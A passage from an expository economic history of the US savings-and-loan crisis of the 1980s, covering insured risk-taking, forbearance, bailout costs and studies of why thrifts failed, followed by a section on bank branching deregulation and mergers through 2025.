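Suppose the bank in the earlier example owes depositors 96, but its assets have fallen from 100 to 90. The safe book still returns 4 percent, so 90 becomes 93.6. The risky book still gains or loses 20 percent with equal probability, so 90 becomes 108 or 72.

| | Close at once | Stay open, safe book | Stay open, risky book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of assets | 90 | 93.6 | 90 |
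| Owners expect | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Insurer expects to lose | 6 | 2.4 | 12 |

With the safe book, the assets still fall 2.4 short of the deposits, so the owners get nothing and the insurer pays 2.4. With the risky book, the owners keep 108 − 96 = 12 if it goes well and lose nothing if it goes badly, an average of 6. The insurer pays 96 − 72 = 24 in the bad case, an average of 12. The risky book therefore raises the insurer's expected loss by 9.6. Of that, 6 goes to the owners and 3.6 comes from the lower average return on the riskier loans.

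Regulators hoped that a thrift left open would invest cautiously, which would cut the insurer's loss from 6 to 2.4 (first and second columns). But the owners have no reason to be cautious, since only risky investments can leave them with anything. If they choose those, keeping the thrift open doubles the expected loss.

Growth makes the gamble more attractive. Suppose the thrift takes in another 100 of insured deposits, at no interest, and puts them into the risky book. It now owes 196 and holds 190, which will become either 228 or 152. On average, the owners receive 16 and the insurer loses 22. Paying interest on the new deposits reduces the owners' gain from growth, but some gain remains until the rate reaches 20 percent, because the owners bear the interest cost only if the gamble succeeds. A cautious bank that earns 4 percent on its loans would lose money if it matched such rates.

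### Growth and bad property loans

Thrifts' total assets grew by 56 percent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice the growth at commercial and savings banks. Some grew much faster. Empire Savings and Loan, in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million of assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983. It paid about 1 percentage point more interest on certificates of deposit than commercial banks did, and large certificates made up more than 90 percent of its liabilities when it failed in March 1984.

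Much of the new money went into property development. Mortgage loans fell from 78 percent of thrifts' assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986, while commercial mortgages and land loans rose from 7.4 percent in 1982 to 12.1 percent in 1985. Thrifts also bought casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC judged that high-risk development loans were probably the main cause of failures after 1982.

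These loans could look profitable long before anything was built. Suppose a developer needed $1 million for two years at 12 percent interest, with a 4 percent fee. The thrift would add the $240,000 in interest and the $40,000 fee to the loan, making it $1.28 million, and then pay itself out of the loan as each came due. It reported income although the developer had paid nothing, and the developer could not miss a payment until the two years were up. A thrift that kept making new loans could hide trouble in the old ones, and some owners used the reported profits to justify paying themselves large dividends. At the fastest-growing thrifts, such fees made up nearly all net income in 1983 and 1984.

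Changes in tax law made the boom and the bust larger. Starbuck and Pant (1996), in *Trying to Help S&Ls*, explain that the 1981 tax law doubled the depreciation that investors could deduct on real estate. Investors formed partnerships to buy buildings that lost money every year, because they could deduct the losses from other income and hope to sell the buildings at a gain. Congress withdrew most of these advantages in 1986. Many partnerships went bankrupt, leaving the thrifts that had lent to them with buildings they could not sell. Texas, where the economy had also slumped, suffered most. Its unprofitable thrifts accounted for 62 percent of the industry's losses in 1987.

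Supervision was weakest when thrifts were growing fastest. In 1984 the average Bank Board examiner earned $24,775, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC, and thrifts often hired away experienced examiners. When the Bank Board moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983, the number of examinations in that district fell by a third and stayed low for two years. The Bank Board began to limit thrifts' growth and direct investment in property in late 1984, over the objections of the industry, the administration and some members of Congress.

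### Foundings, failures and costs by year

The FDIC's history gives the number of new charters, the failures and their estimated cost. The last column is the number of thrifts open at year-end with negative tangible capital.

| Year | New charters | Failures | Assets of failed thrifts, $ billion | Estimated cost, $ billion | Cost, % of assets | Insolvent but open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 68 | 11 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 12 | 43 |
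| 1981 | 25 | 34 | 19.6 | 1.9 | 10 | 112 |
| 1982 | 26 | 73 | 22.2 | 1.5 | 7 | 415 |
| 1983 | 47 | 51 | 13.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 515 |
| 1984 | 133 | 26 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 16 | 695 |
| 1985 | 88 | 54 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 33 | 705 |
| 1986 | 27 | 65 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 52 | 672 |
| 1987 | not given | 59 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 38 | 672 |
| 1988 | not given | 190 | 98.1 | 46.7 | 48 | 508 |

Openings of new thrifts peaked in 1984, when almost 700 existing thrifts were insolvent. Officials had stopped asking whether a community needed another thrift and approved any applicant with competent managers and a sound business plan. The yearly charter counts add up to 414, but the FDIC's printed total is 492, so the yearly counts may omit some new thrifts.

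The number of insolvent thrifts kept rising even as failures fell from their 1982 peak to 26 in 1984, because the FSLIC was closing fewer of them. The drop in failures could have been mistaken for a recovery. The estimated cost of the 190 thrifts the FSLIC closed in 1988 was almost two-thirds of the total for all nine years.

Failures also became more expensive. Those of 1980–82 cost about 8 cents per dollar of the thrifts' assets, and those of 1988 cost 48 cents. In the early years, thrifts lost money on home mortgages because the interest was too low, but most borrowers still repaid. By contrast, an unfinished office block in an overbuilt city might be worth a small fraction of the loan. Some of the rise came from delay in closing insolvent thrifts, which kept paying staff, rent and interest on deposits that their assets could not cover.

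Starbuck and Pant report that 91 percent of thrifts shared the losses of 1981 and 1982, but only 40 percent shared the larger losses of 1987 to 1989. In 1988 and 1989 the interest thrifts earned exceeded the interest they paid by more than ever, so the original interest-rate mismatch cannot explain the later losses.

### The fund runs out

The FSLIC's reserves were $4.6 billion at the end of 1985. A year later they were minus $6.3 billion, and at the end of 1988 they were minus $75 billion. Thrift owners lobbied against a large rescue of the fund, which they expected to pay for. In 1987 Congress let the FSLIC borrow up to $10.8 billion, but no more than $3.75 billion in any 12 months. With so little cash, the FSLIC paid the buyers of failed thrifts in 1988 mostly with promissory notes, guarantees and tax breaks. It estimated that the 1988 deals would cost $38 billion, and by 1990 the FDIC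 estimated $47 billion.

When the state insurance funds ran short in the 1920s, depositors left and the schemes collapsed. But the FSLIC was insolvent for more than two years without a general run. Most savers apparently assumed that the federal government would pay, so the fund had an implicit federal guarantee. Savers did ask for somewhat more interest. In Texas, even sound banks and thrifts had to pay about half a percentage point extra in 1987 to keep their deposits. Part of this premium came from competition with insolvent thrifts, which had little to lose by bidding high, so the premium probably overstates how worried insured savers were.

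President George H. W. Bush proposed a rescue in February 1989, and in August Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act. The act abolished the Bank Board and the FSLIC and put the FDIC in charge of a new thrift insurance fund. It raised capital requirements and gave thrifts five years to stop counting goodwill from past takeovers as capital. It created the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC), a temporary agency that took over insolvent thrifts, paid or transferred their deposits, and sold their assets.

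The act gave the RTC about $50 billion. The administration had expected about 400 more thrifts to fail, but within a year it expected 700 or 800. Congress provided more money in three later laws, but between the second and third the RTC could not always close thrifts when it wanted to. By mid-1995 it had dealt with 747 thrifts that held $394 billion in assets.

The government also had to pay for breaking agreements about goodwill. Buyers had taken over failing thrifts on the understanding that goodwill would count as capital, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had breached those agreements through the 1989 act. By July 2000, 141 buyers had sued.

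### Who paid

In a 2000 study for the FDIC, Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut calculated the final cost of the crisis. They counted 1,043 thrifts, with $519 billion in total assets, that the FSLIC and the RTC closed or sold from 1986 to 1995. About half of the country's insured thrifts disappeared in those ten years, though some merged for ordinary business reasons.

| $ billion | Taxpayers | Thrift industry | Total |
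|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifts handled by the FSLIC | 41.0 | 22.0 | 63.0 |
| Thrifts handled by the RTC | 75.6 | 7.1 | 82.7 |
| Indirect costs | 7.3 | 0 | 7.3 |
| Total | 123.8 | 29.1 | 152.9 |

Taxpayers paid 81 percent and the industry 19 percent. The columns do not add up exactly because the figures are rounded. The indirect costs are mostly taxes that the Treasury gave up to attract buyers. The industry's share includes the $6.1 billion left in the FSLIC's fund, later insurance premiums, and contributions that raised money for bonds. The count starts in 1986 because the fund could pay for earlier failures. The 249 failures of 1980–85 cost roughly another $12 billion, according to the FDIC's yearly estimates.

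Much larger estimates circulated at the time. In September 1991 the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the bailout would cost taxpayers more than $500 billion over 40 years, including interest. Curry and Shibut argue that adding the interest counts the same cost twice. Someone who borrows $100,000 for a house at 10 percent over 30 years pays back almost $316,000, but the house still cost $100,000, because the later payments are worth less in today's money. Future taxpayers do have to pay that interest, but the government could have avoided it by raising taxes immediately.

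### What the delay added

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's economic research agency, estimated in 1991 that failing to close thrifts as soon as they became insolvent had doubled the cost of the bailout. American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says* reports that the CBO attributed $66 billion of the $127 billion total for 1,130 thrifts to this delay. DeGennaro and Thomson object that the CBO looked only at thrifts that eventually failed. A rule of prompt closure would also have closed some that recovered, and the CBO left out the cost of closing them.

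DeGennaro and Thomson therefore started with all 952 undercapitalised thrifts in their study, including those that survived. They estimated that closing the insolvent ones in 1980 would have cost $8.4 billion. By July 1992 the government had closed 361 of them directly, at a cost of $49.7 billion. Discounted to 1980 at the interest rate on Treasury debt, that is $20.3 billion, more than twice the estimated cost of prompt closure. This figure excludes thrifts that had merged beforehand or were still awaiting closure.

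Their early figure depends on guesses about how long the mortgages and deposits would last. Under the least favourable assumptions they tried, the thrifts' shortfall in 1979 was $13.8 billion, still well below $20.3 billion. More seriously, they valued the mortgages at December 1979 interest rates. Rates then rose much higher, so regulators who acted in 1981 would have faced a larger bill. Part of the gap between the two costs therefore reflects bad luck with interest rates rather than gambling by thrifts.

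The same reasoning suggests that a short delay may have been sensible. Selling every thrift's mortgages in mid-1982, near the peak in rates, would have locked in most of the $100 billion loss that Ely calculated. He thinks the best time to close the hopeless thrifts was mid-1983, after rates had fallen and before most of the bad property loans were made. He attributes over half of the losses in insolvent thrifts to compound interest on earlier losses. That share is close to the 59 percent by which discounting reduces DeGennaro and Thomson's cost estimate. The rest is a real additional loss, much of it from buildings nobody needed and branches that should have closed. The cost of delay continued to rise on average between 1985 and 1989, though not in every year, according to *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L*.

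The cost to the insurance funds does not include the effect on the wider economy. Hundtofte measured forbearance in each state by the share of bank and thrift assets held by institutions that stayed open with too little capital. In states with more forbearance, house prices rose faster during the 1980s and then fell behind. A state with forbearance one standard deviation above the average grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly after 1989. Average growth over the whole period was 3 percent.

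Regulators might have been slow to close thrifts in states whose economies were already weakening, which would produce the same pattern. Hundtofte therefore used differences in forbearance that had other causes. His first measure was whether a state had offered savings bank charters long before the crisis, because the FDIC, not the FSLIC, insured those banks. His second was how much forbearance the rest of a state's regulatory district received. The second measure is less convincing because neighbouring states often share a slump, though he compared states only with others in the same broad economic region. Both measures gave similar results, and so did a comparison of counties on either side of state borders.

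## Which thrifts took the risks, and was insurance to blame?

About half of the country's insured thrifts survived the crisis, although all had paid the same premium for the same guarantee. An explanation therefore has to account for why some thrifts failed and others didn't, as well as why so many failed in one decade. The five common explanations overlap but lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Thrifts that should fail | When losses should appear |
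|---|---|---|
| Interest-rate shock | those with many old fixed-rate mortgages and little capital | 1980–82, easing as rates fall |
| Insured gambling | insolvent ones that then grow fast and buy risky assets | a few years after they become insolvent |
| Fraud and looting | those whose controlling owners can pay themselves | soon after such owners take over |
| Regional property busts | those that lent in overbuilt places, whatever their capital | when local prices fall |
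| Weak supervision | those in districts with few examinations | after examinations drop |

### 517 thrifts in the Southeast

Benston, Carhill and Olasov (1991), in *The Failure and Survival of Thrifts*, studied all 517 insured thrifts open at the end of 1984 in seven southeastern states and the District of Columbia, about a sixth of the national total. The region had both growing and declining areas, but it excluded Texas and the other southwestern states where a very large part of the insurer's losses occurred.

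The thrifts' accounts left out much of the damage from high interest rates, so the three economists re-estimated each balance sheet at market value. They projected the cash that loans would bring in and deposits would cost, discounted both at current interest rates, and counted goodwill as worthless. The 517 thrifts had reported combined capital of $5.8 billion, but at market value it was minus $2.3 billion.

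| Position at market value, end of 1984 | Thrifts | Closed by March 1990 | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvent | 220 | 50 | 23% |
| Solvent | 297 | 22 | 7% |

Insolvent thrifts were three times as likely to close as solvent ones and made up 50 of the 72 that closed. This fits the interest-rate explanation, since most of the gap between book and market value came from old fixed-rate home mortgages. It also fits the insured-gambling explanation, in which thrifts start gambling after they become insolvent. Telling the two apart requires looking at what the insolvent thrifts did next.

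Benston and colleagues found little sign that insolvent thrifts gambled by growing quickly. From mid-1982 to the end of 1984, the median thrift in every solvency group grew by roughly a quarter. After 1984, the insolvent thrifts that later closed shrank on average. Among thrifts that stayed open through 1988, the most insolvent grew 6.6 percent in 1985, while those with the most capital grew 25.6 percent, partly because many of them were new and small. Brokered deposits averaged less than 5 percent of liabilities in every group.

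The results are less clear for risky assets, which the study calls nontraditional. These include all commercial and consumer loans, property held for investment, and mortgages other than first mortgages on one-to-four-family homes. A thrift with one percentage point less capital at market value held only 0.3 to 0.7 points more of these assets. The thrifts that closed held more of them, but those insolvent in 1984 did not add noticeably more before they closed. On average, thrifts lost between 4 and 7 percent a year of the money they had put into these assets.

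Insolvent thrifts were also more exposed to interest rates, and they benefited when rates fell. At the end of 1984, the average thrift had more liabilities than assets due to reprice within a year, and the gap equaled 36 percent of its total assets. The gap was wider at weaker thrifts. Mortgage rates then fell from 13.1 percent to 9.3 percent in two years. Among the most insolvent thrifts that stayed open, average capital rose from minus 6 percent of assets to just above zero. But their exposure may not have been a deliberate bet, because a thrift that held mostly old mortgages would have had it without doing anything.

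The 22 solvent thrifts that closed are the ones most likely to have failed because of the new lending powers. They moved quickly into commercial mortgages and had far more overdue loans than the others. Fourteen of them had opened after 1979, and the group had less capital than the solvent thrifts that survived. So at most about 30 percent of the region's failures came from investing in deregulated assets. Benston and colleagues suspect the true share is lower, because their method overvalues loans whose borrowers have not yet had to pay anything. Some of the 22 may therefore have already been insolvent in 1984.

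That flaw also weakens their evidence against gambling. A thrift that had gambled on construction loans in 1983 would probably have looked solvent at the end of 1984, so its rapid growth would have counted as growth by a healthy thrift. They also suggest that supervisors in the region may have kept insolvent thrifts from acting on their incentive to gamble. One of the three worked for the Federal Home Loan Bank of Atlanta, which supervised these thrifts, so this suggestion needs support from outside the region.

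### The 300 largest thrifts

National evidence gives more support to the gambling explanation. According to *Troubled savings and loan institutions*, only 13 percent of the 300 largest thrifts recovered between the end of 1979 and the end of 1989. In the early 1980s, the thrifts that later recovered operated much like those that later failed. In the middle of the decade, those that recovered minimized risk, while the others pursued fast growth and risky assets.

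The later split suggests that a thrift's survival depended on its managers' choices after the interest-rate shock as well as on the mortgages and capital it had in 1979. But grouping thrifts by outcome makes the contrast look sharper than it was at the time. Property lending in 1984 may have looked sensible to many bankers, and thrifts that had been luckier with interest rates were under less pressure to take risks.

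All 300 thrifts were large, and some were in the states with the worst property losses, which may explain part of the difference from the Southeast. Benston and colleagues also summarise work by James Barth and Michael Bradley on thrifts nationwide. Thrifts insolvent under standard accounting rules lost 1.2 percent of their assets in 1985 and 12 percent in 1988. Most of these losses came from outside their ordinary business of collecting and paying interest. By 1988 these thrifts held considerably more commercial mortgages than solvent ones.

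Benston and Michael Koehn found a similar pattern in the share prices of 40 California thrifts from 1978 to 1985. Brokered deposits and direct investments in property were associated with higher risk only at thrifts with little capital, as the gambling theory predicts.

But every troubled thrift among the 300 had the same insurance, and some still chose to be cautious. One reason may be that many thrifts had no owners who could profit from a gamble.

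### Mutual and stock thrifts

A mutual thrift has no shareholders and belongs in name to its depositors, while a stock thrift has shareholders, who can collect dividends and sell their shares at a gain. Starbuck and Pant note that nearly all early savings and loans were mutuals.

Rasmusen (1988), in *Mutual Banks and Stock Banks*, explains that the managers of a mutual are effectively their own bosses because depositors rarely vote and nobody can buy up their votes to take control. The president of one San Diego savings and loan admitted that no depositor had come to an annual meeting in 30 years. In 1958, a depositor lost a lawsuit he had brought after his mutual returned his deposit instead of giving him the list of other depositors he had requested before the annual meeting.

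A mutual's managers can take part of its earnings as comfortable salaries, light work and jobs for relatives, but the law limits how much. Suppose these benefits are worth 1 a year to the manager of the bank in the earlier example, as long as it survives. The safe book gives him 1 for certain. The risky book gives him an average of 0.5, because the bank fails half the time and he cannot keep the extra profit when it survives. He chooses the safe book even if deposits are fully insured, whereas the owners of a stock bank would choose the risky one.

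If the mutual is already insolvent, the manager's choice depends on what he expects regulators to do. If they were certain to close it unless it recovered, he would prefer the risky book, which gives him some chance of keeping his job. If they leave insolvent thrifts open, as they did in the early 1980s, he keeps his salary by doing nothing, and a large loss might prompt them to act. Forbearance could therefore make a mutual's manager cautious while giving a stock thrift's owners time to gamble.

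Rasmusen argues that this caution attracted savers before the New Deal. Savers could not judge a bank's loans, so they chose mutual banks, whose managers had little reason to make dangerous ones. Deposit insurance removed that reason to prefer a mutual.

The southeastern thrifts mostly fit this account. Nontraditional assets averaged about 20 percent of all assets in 1985–88, and mutuals held 8 to 13 percentage points less of them than stock thrifts with similar capital. Mutuals' managers also avoided risky borrowers, and mutuals had fewer overdue mortgages. But the rise in interest rates had made most of the industry insolvent, and mutuals had lost more from it, by 1 to 2 percent of assets, because they kept more fixed-rate home loans.

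Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, compared stock and mutual thrifts during the 1980s. Profits varied more at stock thrifts, and mutuals that converted to stock ownership then put more money into risky assets. A companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997), examined a matched pair of thrifts. One converted to stock ownership and took large risks, while the other did not.

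Two thrifts can show how conversion might change behaviour, but not how often it did. Thrifts also chose whether to convert, so those that did may have had managers who already wanted to take more risk. Randall Kroszner and Philip Strahan argued in 1996 that the Bank Board, which had too little money to close insolvent thrifts, encouraged conversions to bring private capital into the industry. If so, some thrifts converted because they were short of capital, which would also have made gambling attractive.

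### Looting

In *Looting*, a 1993 paper in the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity, George Akerlof and Paul Romer described how owners can profit by bankrupting their own firm, without gambling on its success. Let *V* be what the firm is worth to its owners if they run it honestly, and *M* the most they can pay themselves before anyone stops them. If *M* is greater than *V*, they do better by taking *M* and letting the firm go bankrupt. Limited liability lets them keep what they took, and the insurer repays the depositors.

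In a version of the earlier example, the bank has assets of 100 and deposits of 96, and with the safe book it is worth 8 to its owners after a year.

1. The owners take in another 100 of insured deposits, at no interest, and lend it to developers. The projects will be worth only 60.
2. The loans carry 12 percent interest and a 4 percent fee, both added to the loan. The bank reports 16 of income, although the developers have paid nothing. With 4 from its old loans, it reports a profit of 20.
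3. Regulators let the owners pay out half of reported profit, so they take 10.
4. When the loans go bad, the bank has 104 + 60 − 10 = 154 and owes depositors 196. The insurer pays the missing 42.

The owners end up with 10 instead of 8, a gain of 2, while the insurer loses 42. The other 40 went into projects that weren't worth building. Once *M* exceeds *V*, the owners no longer care what happens after they have been paid. They would approve any loan that raised this year's reported profit, however large the later loss. Akerlof and Romer stressed that looters can therefore cause losses many times larger than what they take.

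The model also helps explain why the incentive to loot grew when it did. Rising interest rates cut *V* at almost every thrift. The accounting changes of the early 1980s raised *M* by increasing reported profit and capital, which let owners withdraw more without breaking a rule. Insurance had existed throughout, but looting became worthwhile at many thrifts within about three years.

Owners who gamble and owners who loot can hold similar loans, but only the gamblers have reason to vet them. A gambler keeps the profit if the project succeeds, so he wants to know what the land is worth and whether the developer is competent, whereas a looter has already been paid. Akerlof and Romer pointed to Texas thrifts that made large loans with missing paperwork and unrealistic appraisals, which makes little sense for a gambler. They also argued that looting could spread, because heavy lending raised land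 prices and persuaded honest developers that demand was strong.

Carelessness can produce the same evidence, however. Many managers had never made a commercial loan before 1980, and inexperienced lenders also accept bad appraisals. *Troubled savings and loan institutions* found no evidence that managers of unsuccessful thrifts had taken more perquisites than managers of successful ones. That counts against one form of self-dealing, but owners could take far more through dividends and loans to their own businesses. Dividends are ambiguous evidence too. Kroszner and Strahan argued that regulators let thrifts pay them partly to attract new investors.

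Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the thrifts' losses fraud caused. In 1989 the GAO reported fraud or insider abuse at all 26 failed thrifts in one of its reviews. But it had chosen expensive failures, and abuse at a thrift does not show that abuse caused most of its losses. Benston and colleagues thought the share of losses due to illegal behaviour might never be known. Looting would be hard to count even with complete records, since much of it could be legal.

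### Imitation among thrifts

Thrift managers also watched other thrifts. The sociologist Heather Haveman studied California thrifts as they entered new markets after deregulation. In *Follow the Leader* (1993), she found that thrifts tended to follow profitable ones into a market, and that large thrifts also followed other large ones. As with the founding of banks, entry first rose with the number of successful firms already in the market and then fell as competition grew.

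Imitation could have made the property losses worse even if no one meant to exploit the insurer. A thrift that lent on land in 1983 reported fees at once and bad loans much later, so it looked most attractive to copy just before the losses appeared. Imitation would lead solvent thrifts as well as insolvent ones to grow fast and take on risky assets, which fits what happened in the Southeast better than the simple gambling theory does.

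Entering new markets sometimes helped thrifts. In an earlier study of California thrifts (1992), Haveman found that change could improve financial performance and survival when conditions had shifted sharply and the new business built on skills a thrift already had. A ban on all new kinds of lending would have prevented some useful changes along with the ruinous ones.

Hayagreeva Rao and Eric Neilsen (1992) studied the mortality of mutual and stock thrifts from 1960 to 1987. The long period is useful because mutuals had more to lose when interest rates rose, while stock thrifts had more to lose when property loans failed. A study of 1981 alone and a study of 1988 alone could reach opposite conclusions about which type was safer.

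### Property prices and examiners

Falling property prices damaged thrifts whatever their owners intended. In the Southeast, a 10 percent fall in a state's property prices was associated with a rise of 1 to 2 percentage points in the share of overdue mortgages, which averaged 2 to 3 percent. In Texas and its neighbours, the fall in oil prices did far more harm. Commercial banks in Texas also failed in large numbers, although they had a different regulator and had not started the decade with the thrifts' mortgage losses.

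But thrifts could get into trouble without a local slump. Florida's economy stayed stable through the 1980s while its thrifts' finances deteriorated badly. Benston and colleagues cite research attributing this to stronger competition, which lowers charter value. Thrifts also affected property prices, since their lending had paid for many of the surplus buildings.

The best evidence on supervision comes from 1983, when the Bank Board moved its regional office from Little Rock to Dallas and examinations in the district fell by a third. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in a 2017 Federal Reserve paper that thrifts in the district then took more risk than comparable thrifts elsewhere. Because the move had nothing to do with the thrifts' condition, it served as a natural experiment and provides better evidence than a simple comparison of strict and lenient districts. However, the district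 included Texas and Louisiana, so the oil economy may explain some of the difference.

This result helps reconcile the evidence from the Southeast with the national evidence. Insolvent thrifts may have gambled only where examiners were scarce.

### How much of the cost each explanation can carry

Thrift failures cost the insurers and taxpayers about $165 billion in 1980–95, including $153 billion for failures after 1985. The interest-rate shock explains perhaps a quarter of the total. Closing insolvent thrifts promptly in early 1983 would have cost $25 billion, which grows to $42 billion with six years of interest at 9 percent. This estimate leaves out thrifts that were insolvent only at market value, so the share could be higher, but many of those thrifts recovered when rates fell.

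Most of the remaining cost arose while insolvent thrifts stayed open, or from property loans made after 1982. The Congressional Budget Office attributed about half of its estimated total to delay. Delay let gambling, looting and ordinary losses continue, so it overlaps with other causes in a way that an interest-rate shock does not. For example, a bad loan on a Dallas office block by an insolvent thrift that nobody had examined belongs under insured gambling, the property bust, weak supervision and delay, so percentages for these causes would add up to far more than 100.

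We can set some limits on how much each cause contributed. Texas's share of the 1987 losses suggests that the regional bust could account for well over half of the cost in the worst years, though much less over the whole period. New lending powers explain at most 30 percent of failures in the Southeast, but those failures came after 1984, when the insurer's loss per dollar of failed assets was rising sharply. Outright theft was probably a small part of the total. Looting in Akerlof and Romer's wider sense could be a larger part, because most of its cost is waste rather than money taken.

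Deposit insurance alone cannot explain the timing of the failures, because thrifts had been insured since 1934 and few failed before 1980. The guarantee became expensive after interest rates, property lending, accounting rules and supervision all changed within a few years. Higher insurance limits also made the guarantee somewhat broader. Starbuck and Pant think longer-term trends had already made a disaster of some size inevitable.

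Even so, insurance was probably necessary for a crisis of this size. Before the 1930s, savers in thrifts held shares that they could not readily withdraw, and the average mortgage ran for about 11 years. Insurance turned the shares into something close to ordinary deposits, while mortgages became longer. The economist Edward Kane argued that thrifts could not have combined such long loans with such short deposits if savers had borne the risk. Uninsured savers would also have had good reason to withdraw their money in 1981, when most thrifts were insolvent at market value. A run then would have closed many thrifts that later recovered, and savers would have taken the losses. It would also have deprived insolvent thrifts of the new deposits that funded the property loans of 1983 to 1985.

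## Branching, mergers and new banks, 1978 to 2026

### How the limits on branching fell

While thrifts were failing, the states were removing their limits on where commercial banks could do business. In the 1970s a bank could rarely operate outside its home state, and in many states it could not open an office in the next county. Jeon and Miller distinguish between states that allowed branches anywhere within their borders, states that allowed a few, and states that kept unit banking. Federal laws of 1927 and 1933 generally ruled out branches across state lines. A bank holding company, a firm that owns one or more banks, could still expand by buying a separately chartered bank in another state, until Congress prohibited such purchases in 1956 unless the other state chose to allow them.

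Small banks had defended the limits on branching for decades. According to Marquis and Lounsbury, in *Vive la Résistance* (2007), bankers' associations in Kansas, Missouri and Pennsylvania opposed branching in 1923. In a Nebraska survey of the mid-1930s, 90 percent of executives of single-office banks opposed it. They argued that a distant head office would neglect local borrowers. Larger banks replied that branches made a bank safer by spreading its loans over several places. The country banks that failed alongside their farmers in the 1920s gave this argument some support.

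Maine was the first state to use the exception. Its 1975 law, in force from 1978, let companies from other states buy Maine banks if their home states offered Maine companies the same right. Little happened until 1982, when New York passed a similar law and Massachusetts opened its market only to the other New England states. Similar regional agreements then spread across most of the country. By the time Congress acted, every state except Hawaii let in outside holding companies and all but three allowed statewide branching, according to the Cato Institute article on branching.

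The Riegle–Neal Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act of 1994 let holding companies buy banks in any state from September 1995. From June 1997 a company could also merge its banks in different states into a single bank with branches, unless a state opted out. The act mostly completed a change the states had been making one by one.

### What branching did to losses and costs

Because the states acted in different years, economists could compare those that had opened up with those that had not yet done so. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, did this in several papers. In simplified form, their equation is

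outcome = the state's usual level + the national level that year + *c* × (the state allows statewide branching) + other conditions.

Suppose one state allows branching in 1982 and another waits until 1988. Between 1981 and 1983, loan losses fall from 1.0 to 0.9 percent of loans in the first state and rise from 1.0 to 1.2 percent in the second. The estimated effect is −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3 percentage points. Subtracting the second state's change removes what the recession of those years would have done to the first, so a national trend isn't counted as an effect of the law.

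*Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency* (Jayaratne and Strahan, 1998) found that banks' operating costs and loan losses fell sharply after a state allowed statewide branching, and fell less after a state let in out-of-state companies. *The Benefits of Branching* (1997) reported that banks passed most of the savings on to borrowers through lower loan rates, but found weaker evidence of cause and effect for interstate banking.

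They attributed much of the gain to lending moving from badly run banks to well-run ones. Suppose a careful bank loses 0.5 percent of its loans a year and a careless rival loses 1.5 percent. If each makes half of a state's loans, the state's loss rate is 1 percent. If branching lets the careful bank expand until it makes 80 percent of the loans, the rate drops to 0.7 percent, although neither bank has improved. The old laws had limited the size of well-run banks, which protected badly run ones from competition.

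This result seems to conflict with the theory of charter value, which predicts that more competition makes owners less afraid of losing their bank and so more willing to take risks. Both could be true if branching lowered the value of a protected small-town charter but raised the value of a charter held by a good manager, who could now expand. The banks that gained market share would then have had more to lose by taking risks.

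States also chose when to deregulate, so the comparison is not a true experiment. Texas allowed statewide branching only in the late 1980s, after heavy loan losses, and its losses would probably have fallen over the next few years under any law. Randall Kroszner and Strahan found in 1999 that states where small banks were weaker tended to deregulate earlier. If those banks were weak because better-run rivals had already begun to displace them, some of the improvement would have happened without deregulation.

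Bank customers did not gain from every merger. Robin Prager and Timothy Hannan found in 1998 that mergers that increased a bank's share of a local market raised the price customers paid for deposit accounts. Branching laws and mergers often had opposite effects on local competition, because a new branch adds a competitor to a town and a merger between neighbouring banks removes one.

### Most banks disappeared through mergers

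The number of commercial banks fell from 14,496 in 1984 to 3,815 in 2025. To divide the fall between mergers and failures, one can add the banks that opened to the starting number and subtract those that failed. At least 3,800 banks opened over the period, and roughly 2,100 failed by the FDIC's counts. So

14,496 + 3,800 − 2,100 − mergers ≈ 3,815,

which puts the number of banks lost through mergers at a little over 12,000, about six for every failure. The figure is rough because some of the counts include savings institutions.

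Many of these mergers did not change who owned the bank. In a state that banned branches, a holding company might own 30 banks in 30 towns, each with its own charter and board of directors. Once the law allowed branching, the company could combine them into one bank with 30 offices. The official count of banks then fell by 29, even if every office stayed open.

Jeon and Miller used yearly data on bank openings, failures and mergers in every state from 1978 to 1998 to test how much the laws mattered. They measured each state's openness to branching by its average number of branches per bank. Where that average was one standard deviation higher, new charters and mergers were each about a third of a standard deviation more common, while failures were no more frequent. Laws on interstate ownership had little consistent effect, except that mergers increased after the 1994 act.

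The merger result comes partly from how branching is measured. When one bank absorbs another and keeps its offices, the number of branches per bank rises automatically, so a state with many mergers will look more open to branching. The finding of no effect on failures is more informative, because critics had expected competition to bankrupt small banks. Most small banks that could not compete probably sold before they failed. Jeon and Miller found weaker evidence that a rise in failures led to more mergers in later years, which they attribute to weak banks seeing others fail and selling in time.

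### Takeovers and new local banks

New banks kept opening while existing ones merged. Marquis and Lounsbury counted 1,136 new banks in 379 metropolitan areas between 1994 and 2002, with fewer than 50 founded in 1994 and more than 200 in 1999. Over the same years, 1,939 smaller local banks in these areas were acquired, 1,195 by out-of-town buyers and 744 by other local banks.

In the study, each additional takeover by an out-of-town bank was associated with about 9 percent more new banks in an area over the following two years, and each additional takeover by a local bank with about 5 percent more, after allowing for the area's income, population growth, savings and existing banks. New banks were also less common in areas with many large banks active in consumer, business and property lending, perhaps because founders feared competing with them.

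Marquis and Lounsbury attribute the larger effect of outside buyers to local resistance. Many bankers and customers believed that a community should control its own banks, and takeovers by national companies went against that belief. Bankers who left or lost their jobs after such a takeover knew the local borrowers and could start a rival bank. If this explanation is right, outside takeovers should have led to the most new banks in places with many bankers, and Marquis and Lounsbury found this pattern. The number of bankers had no clear effect by itself or in combination with local takeovers.

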